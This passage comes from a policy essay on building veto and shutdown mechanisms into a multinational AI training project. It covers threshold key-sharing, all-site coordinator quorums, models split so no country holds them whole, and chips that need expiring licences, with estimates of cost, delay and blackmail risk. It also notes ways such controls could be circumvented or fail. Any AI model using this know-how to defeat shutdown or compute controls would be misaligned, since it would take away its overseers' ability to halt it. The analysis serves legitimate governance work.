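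A kill switch also works only if the signal reaches the chips. Petrie (2025) notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are physically shielded and have no internet connection. He prefers a dead man's switch, which stops the chips unless they keep receiving permission to run.

### What can six of nine keys unlock?

A project can split a decryption key so that any six of nine parts are enough to recover it. The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, is easiest to see with three parts, of which any two are enough. Suppose the secret key is 7. The project picks a random straight line that passes through 7 at x = 0:

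y = 7 + 3x

The three members receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could start at any value. To require six of nine members, the project uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

If k of n members have to agree, the number of refusals needed to block decryption is

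n − k + 1 = 9 − 6 + 1 = 4

No single founding member, including the United States, has a veto over the stored weights. Without the United States, the other eight still have more parts than they need. But the United States can block every major decision in the voting, because the other members have at most 48% of the votes.

The keys mainly protect stored copies of the weights. Chips calculate with decrypted numbers, so during training the weights are readable in memory. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode that shields data in use even from the machine's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports, however, that the H100's mode did not yet support jobs that use more than one GPU. A member that withholds its part of the key therefore has no effect on chips that are already training.

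The refusal matters when the run has to restart from a checkpoint. Anyone can lock a new checkpoint with the public key, but opening one requires permission. Suppose the project requires all nine parts of the private key and D refuses to supply its part. With ordinary lockstep software, the run crashes soon after D leaves and can't restart. With software like Meta's or Google's, the other sites may not need a checkpoint for weeks. The better the project's fault tolerance, the longer D's refusal takes to halt the run.

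Joint keys also slow down legitimate restarts. If the run has to restart from a stored copy once a week and the governments take six hours to approve each restart, the project loses almost 4% of its time. Each government could let a server approve restarts automatically until an official intervenes, but then the project depends on nine servers.

### What does a quorum of all sites cost?

The simplest way to build in a veto is to set the coordinator's quorum to all sites, so that merging stops if D withdraws. In Google's test of this setting, the other learners waited with their chips idle, so A, B and C would soon stop training too.

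As *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports, goodput was 84% when the coordinator required all eight learners, compared with 100% when one was enough. At 84%, a run that should take 90 days takes

90 / 0.84 = 107 days

The loss came from differences in speed, so sites with identical chips would lose less. But an international project is likely to have mixed hardware, as Google's test did.

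Outages add to the cost. If eight sites fail independently and each is up 99% of the time, the share of time when all eight are up is

0.99⁸ = 0.92

If a rule requires all eight sites, the run stops 8% of the time. Without the rule, it loses only the 1% of computing that is unavailable on average. The 90-day run takes 98 days with the rule and 91 without it. If the losses from outages and uneven speed multiply, goodput falls to 77% and the run takes about 116 days. It might take less time, because outages at different sites sometimes coincide, or more, because each restart takes time.

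Most of this disruption is avoidable, because D's consent doesn't have to depend on D's chips. The coordinator could merge whatever results arrive, but stop if it has not received a signed message of consent from each country in the past three days. A slow site would then not delay the others, and a site could lose power for two days without interrupting them. The message is tiny, so a government whose main cables had failed could send it by satellite. The drawback is that the run could continue for up to three days after D stopped sending consent.

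### A model that no country has in full

The project could also give each country different layers and keep no copies elsewhere, so that training stops when D withdraws. But the partners might replace D's layers with an average of the neighbouring ones.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could make it harder for any participant in a volunteer network to collect a whole model. The aim is to let participants train a model together and sell access to it without any of them being able to take all of it away. Participants could otherwise collect the parts one by one by leaving and rejoining under new names. The method keeps changing the parts so that those from different times don't fit together.

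A simple case has one weight on each side of a boundary between two sites. C multiplies its result by 6 and D multiplies it by 0.5, so together they multiply it by 3. Now C multiplies its weight by a random number, say 4, and D divides its weight by the same number:

before: 6 × 0.5 = 3

after: 24 × 0.125 = 3

The model works as before, but combining C's old weight with D's new one gives 6 × 0.125 = 0.75, which is wrong. Real models use large random matrices in place of the number 4. Both sides delete the matrix after applying it and repeat the procedure at regular intervals.

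In tests on three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, the procedure added 1.6% to training time when applied every 100 steps. With the recommended type of matrix, the final loss was within 0.01 of the loss from normal training. The team also combined layers from different points in the training of a model with a billion weights. The result was about as bad as a model with random weights, and repairing it took at least 60% as much training as starting from scratch.

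Averaging the layers of D's neighbours would probably fail in such a model, because each site's layers would use a different internal coding, though nobody seems to have tested this. An old copy of D's layers would also be useless unless the partners had saved their own layers at the same point in training.

This veto is hard to overrule, since the partners lack part of the model, but it makes accidents very damaging. Long and colleagues keep several replicas of every part so that the run survives when a participant drops out. To give D a veto, the project would have to keep all copies of D's layers at D, where a fire could destroy them. A safer arrangement is to store backups abroad and encrypt them with a key that only D's government has. The partners could then restore the layers after a fire only if D's government cooperated, so D would keep its veto.

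Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect the complete weights, which also rules out some safety evaluations. If a government asked for a veto because it feared the model, the veto might make the model harder to examine. So far, the team has tested the method only in simulations on a single machine.

### Chips that need permission

The most thorough design puts the veto into the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that start a job only after all parties have signed it cryptographically, and calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also applies the approval to the start of a run. If D approved the run in January and became worried in March, its signature would already have allowed the run to start, so D needs a permission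 that expires.

Such permissions already exist for other purposes. The American think tank CNAS (2024) notes that some commercial hardware requires a licence key that the manufacturer renews periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version for AI chips in which each licence unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, the speed drops to 1% of normal. This would in practice halt a training run, since ten days of remaining work would take 1,000 days.

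Petrie's design adds thousands of small circuits to every chip. Each controls something the chip can't do without, such as addition or passing on messages, and works as follows:

1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authorising party.
2. That party signs the number with its secret key. The signature is the licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip. If it is valid, the circuit adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
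4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops and the chip's calculations fail.

A random number prevents anyone from using the same licence twice. The design has 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, which take up about 0.5% of an H100. Petrie mentions licences that need the consent of several independent parties, but leaves them to future work. Even if four countries each needed their own set of circuits, the four sets would take up about 2% of the chip.

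The signing is also manageable. Petrie's estimates include a case with 1,000 circuits per chip and two licences per circuit per day. For 100,000 chips, each country would have to sign

100,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 200 million licences a day

or about 2,300 a second, which ordinary servers can do.

Restarts are more of a problem. Each chip starts with an allowance of zero when it is switched on, so a machine that loses power needs new licences from every country before it can rejoin the run. If nine countries each run a licence server that is reachable 99% of the time, at least one server will be unreachable about 9% of the time. Something breaks several times an hour in a large run, so the servers would have to be very reliable and grant licences without waiting for an official to approve them.

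Petrie suggests making licences valid for several days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. This also delays the veto. Suppose the partners have just renewed a seven-day licence when D decides to stop the run with ten days to go. The run halts with three days of work left, and the partners have a nearly finished model. One-day licences would leave nine days of work undone, but a two-day cable fault would then stop every chip in the project.

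*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a more ambitious design, in which each AI chip shares a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces agreed rules. A small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, would all have to sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would lock if the approvers had not signed a new one. Any one approver could therefore, in principle, stop the whole AI industry by refusing to sign. But a 90-day run that began just after a renewal would finish before the chips locked, so this veto would mostly affect the next run.

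None of this hardware exists in the form a joint project would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a system in which several parties jointly control training runs, and it lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question. It also cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common.

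| Design | When the run halts after D refuses | Who could change the rule | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of all sites | after a few steps, or when D's consent expires | whoever runs the coordinator | available in existing software |
| Model divided among countries | within the current step | nobody, unless the others obtain or rebuild D's layers | dividing models is routine, but the unextractable version is experimental |
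| Checkpoints that need every member's key | at the next restart from storage | all key holders together | encryption is mature, but does not yet cover large runs in progress |
| Chips that need every member's licence | when the last licence runs out | nobody without new chips, if the keys are wired in | no prototype with several signatories |

The designs also differ in whether a veto stops use of the model as well as training. Under a quorum rule, a veto ends joint training, but the partners can still use the model as it stands, which matters most near the end of a run. Chips without a licence can neither train nor run the model. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating chips for research from chips for deployment, so that a veto on development would not shut down services that people already rely on.

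### How many refusals should it take?

The same hardware can give a veto to everyone or to no one. If a licence needs the signatures of all nine founding members, one refusal stops the chips. If any one signature is enough, which Aarne and Petrie propose as a protection against abuse, all nine have to refuse. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of refusing during the run, and they decide independently:

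| Signatures required | Refusals that halt the run | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| all nine | 1 | 37% |
| six (two thirds) | 4 | 0.06% |
| five (majority) | 5 | 0.003% |
| any one | 9 | practically zero |

Real governments influence each other, so four of them are more likely to refuse together than the table indicates. Still, the difference between requiring unanimity and requiring two thirds is very large.

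Unanimity would be more workable with fewer approvers. Aarne and Petrie would restrict the approvers to powerful states or blocs and let smaller states share one vote. With three approvers instead of nine, the chance of a halt is 14%. But a small country would then have to persuade its bloc before it could stop a training run.

The effect of a unanimity rule also depends on what happens by default. If chips stop unless every member agrees to continue, the most cautious member decides, but if they keep running until every member agrees on a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant member does. Aarne and Petrie warn of the second case, because a larger group of approvers will usually include a government willing to take more risks. To build in a veto over training, a project therefore needs permissions that expire, as well as a rule about who signs them.

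Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules when the approvers can't agree on new ones, so that no single approver could make demands by withholding approval. This largely removes the veto, but with three approvers, any two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Under any supermajority rule, enough members could also agree on rules that single out one country's chips. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto, unless they thought they were as likely to be in the majority as outside it.

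Other proposals leave the decision to a central body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a national regulator or treaty body issue the licences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let a treaty body pause a training run that showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the run could resume only if that body approved. D would then have to convince the body to pause the run, and the body's decision would bind all the sites.

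### Is a veto for every member worth having?

Forethought wants the safeguards because one partner might take over the project. If that partner controlled the buildings, a licence system could still stop the chips, but a switch at D's own site could not. This protection doesn't require giving every member a veto. If chips needed six of nine signatures and the United States seized the data centres, the other eight members could refuse to sign. A single-country veto adds protection only when a country's partners tolerate the takeover or join it.

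A veto also helps a country that is alone in thinking the model too dangerous. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, explains why a collective stop may come too late. A model that many participants train and run together keeps going as long as enough of them stay online to hold it. To stop it, they would all have to withdraw within a short time, but those who stay earn money from it. Forethought's members would have the same incentive to stay, because they would own shares in the project. With a veto, one government that took the danger seriously could stop the training run. Aarne and Petrie add that development that might affect all of humanity could reasonably require the consent of all major stakeholders.

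A veto can also be useful without anyone exercising it. Aarne and Petrie expect countries that are behind in AI to use it as leverage, for example to make the leading countries slow down or share their technology. They compare it to a proposal in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and consider the veto less likely to lead to conflict. Forethought thinks some countries might threaten cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres if the United States tried to build AGI alone, and a formal right to stop the chips would be a much safer way for them to act on their fears.

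But the same leverage allows blackmail. Without a veto, a small member can withhold only its own chips, which the partners could replace for about $41 million. With a veto, it can block all 100,000 chips, whose computing over 100 days is worth, at the same rental price,

100,000 × 24 × 100 × $2.74 = $658 million

This is 16 times as much, not counting the value of the model. Any of the nine members could make such a threat, and each would have reason to hold out until the others had settled.

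Outsiders would benefit from the veto too. A hostile state that wanted to stop the project would only need to disable, bribe or intimidate its weakest member. Accidents would be just as damaging. Petrie notes that if someone destroyed every copy of a signing key, the chips that depended on it would never work again. Backups in several places reduce that risk, but each backup is another thing to guard against theft. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country that secretly found a way around the controls would gain even more, because it could refuse to sign for the others and keep training alone.

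Some countries would refuse to join a project on these terms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the main objection to remote shutdown as political, since many states will not accept that others can switch off their chips. Forethought's proposal gives the United States a majority of the votes because Forethought doubts that the country would join otherwise. The project's members would also agree to ban frontier training outside it, so one veto would stop such training in all nine countries while non-members continued. The United States could easily find working alone more attractive.

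Two-thirds control therefore seems the better choice for most projects. It protects the members against a takeover by one of them, survives accidents in up to three countries and leaves little room for blackmail. Its drawback is that a single member who objects cannot stop the run, even if that member is right about the danger.

A limited right to pause would help that country, with smaller drawbacks than a veto. For example, each member could stop the run once for 10 days and present its evidence, after which the chips would resume unless at least four members refused permission. If all nine used this right one after another, the run would lose 90 days. A member that used it to extract money could threaten only a 10-day delay.
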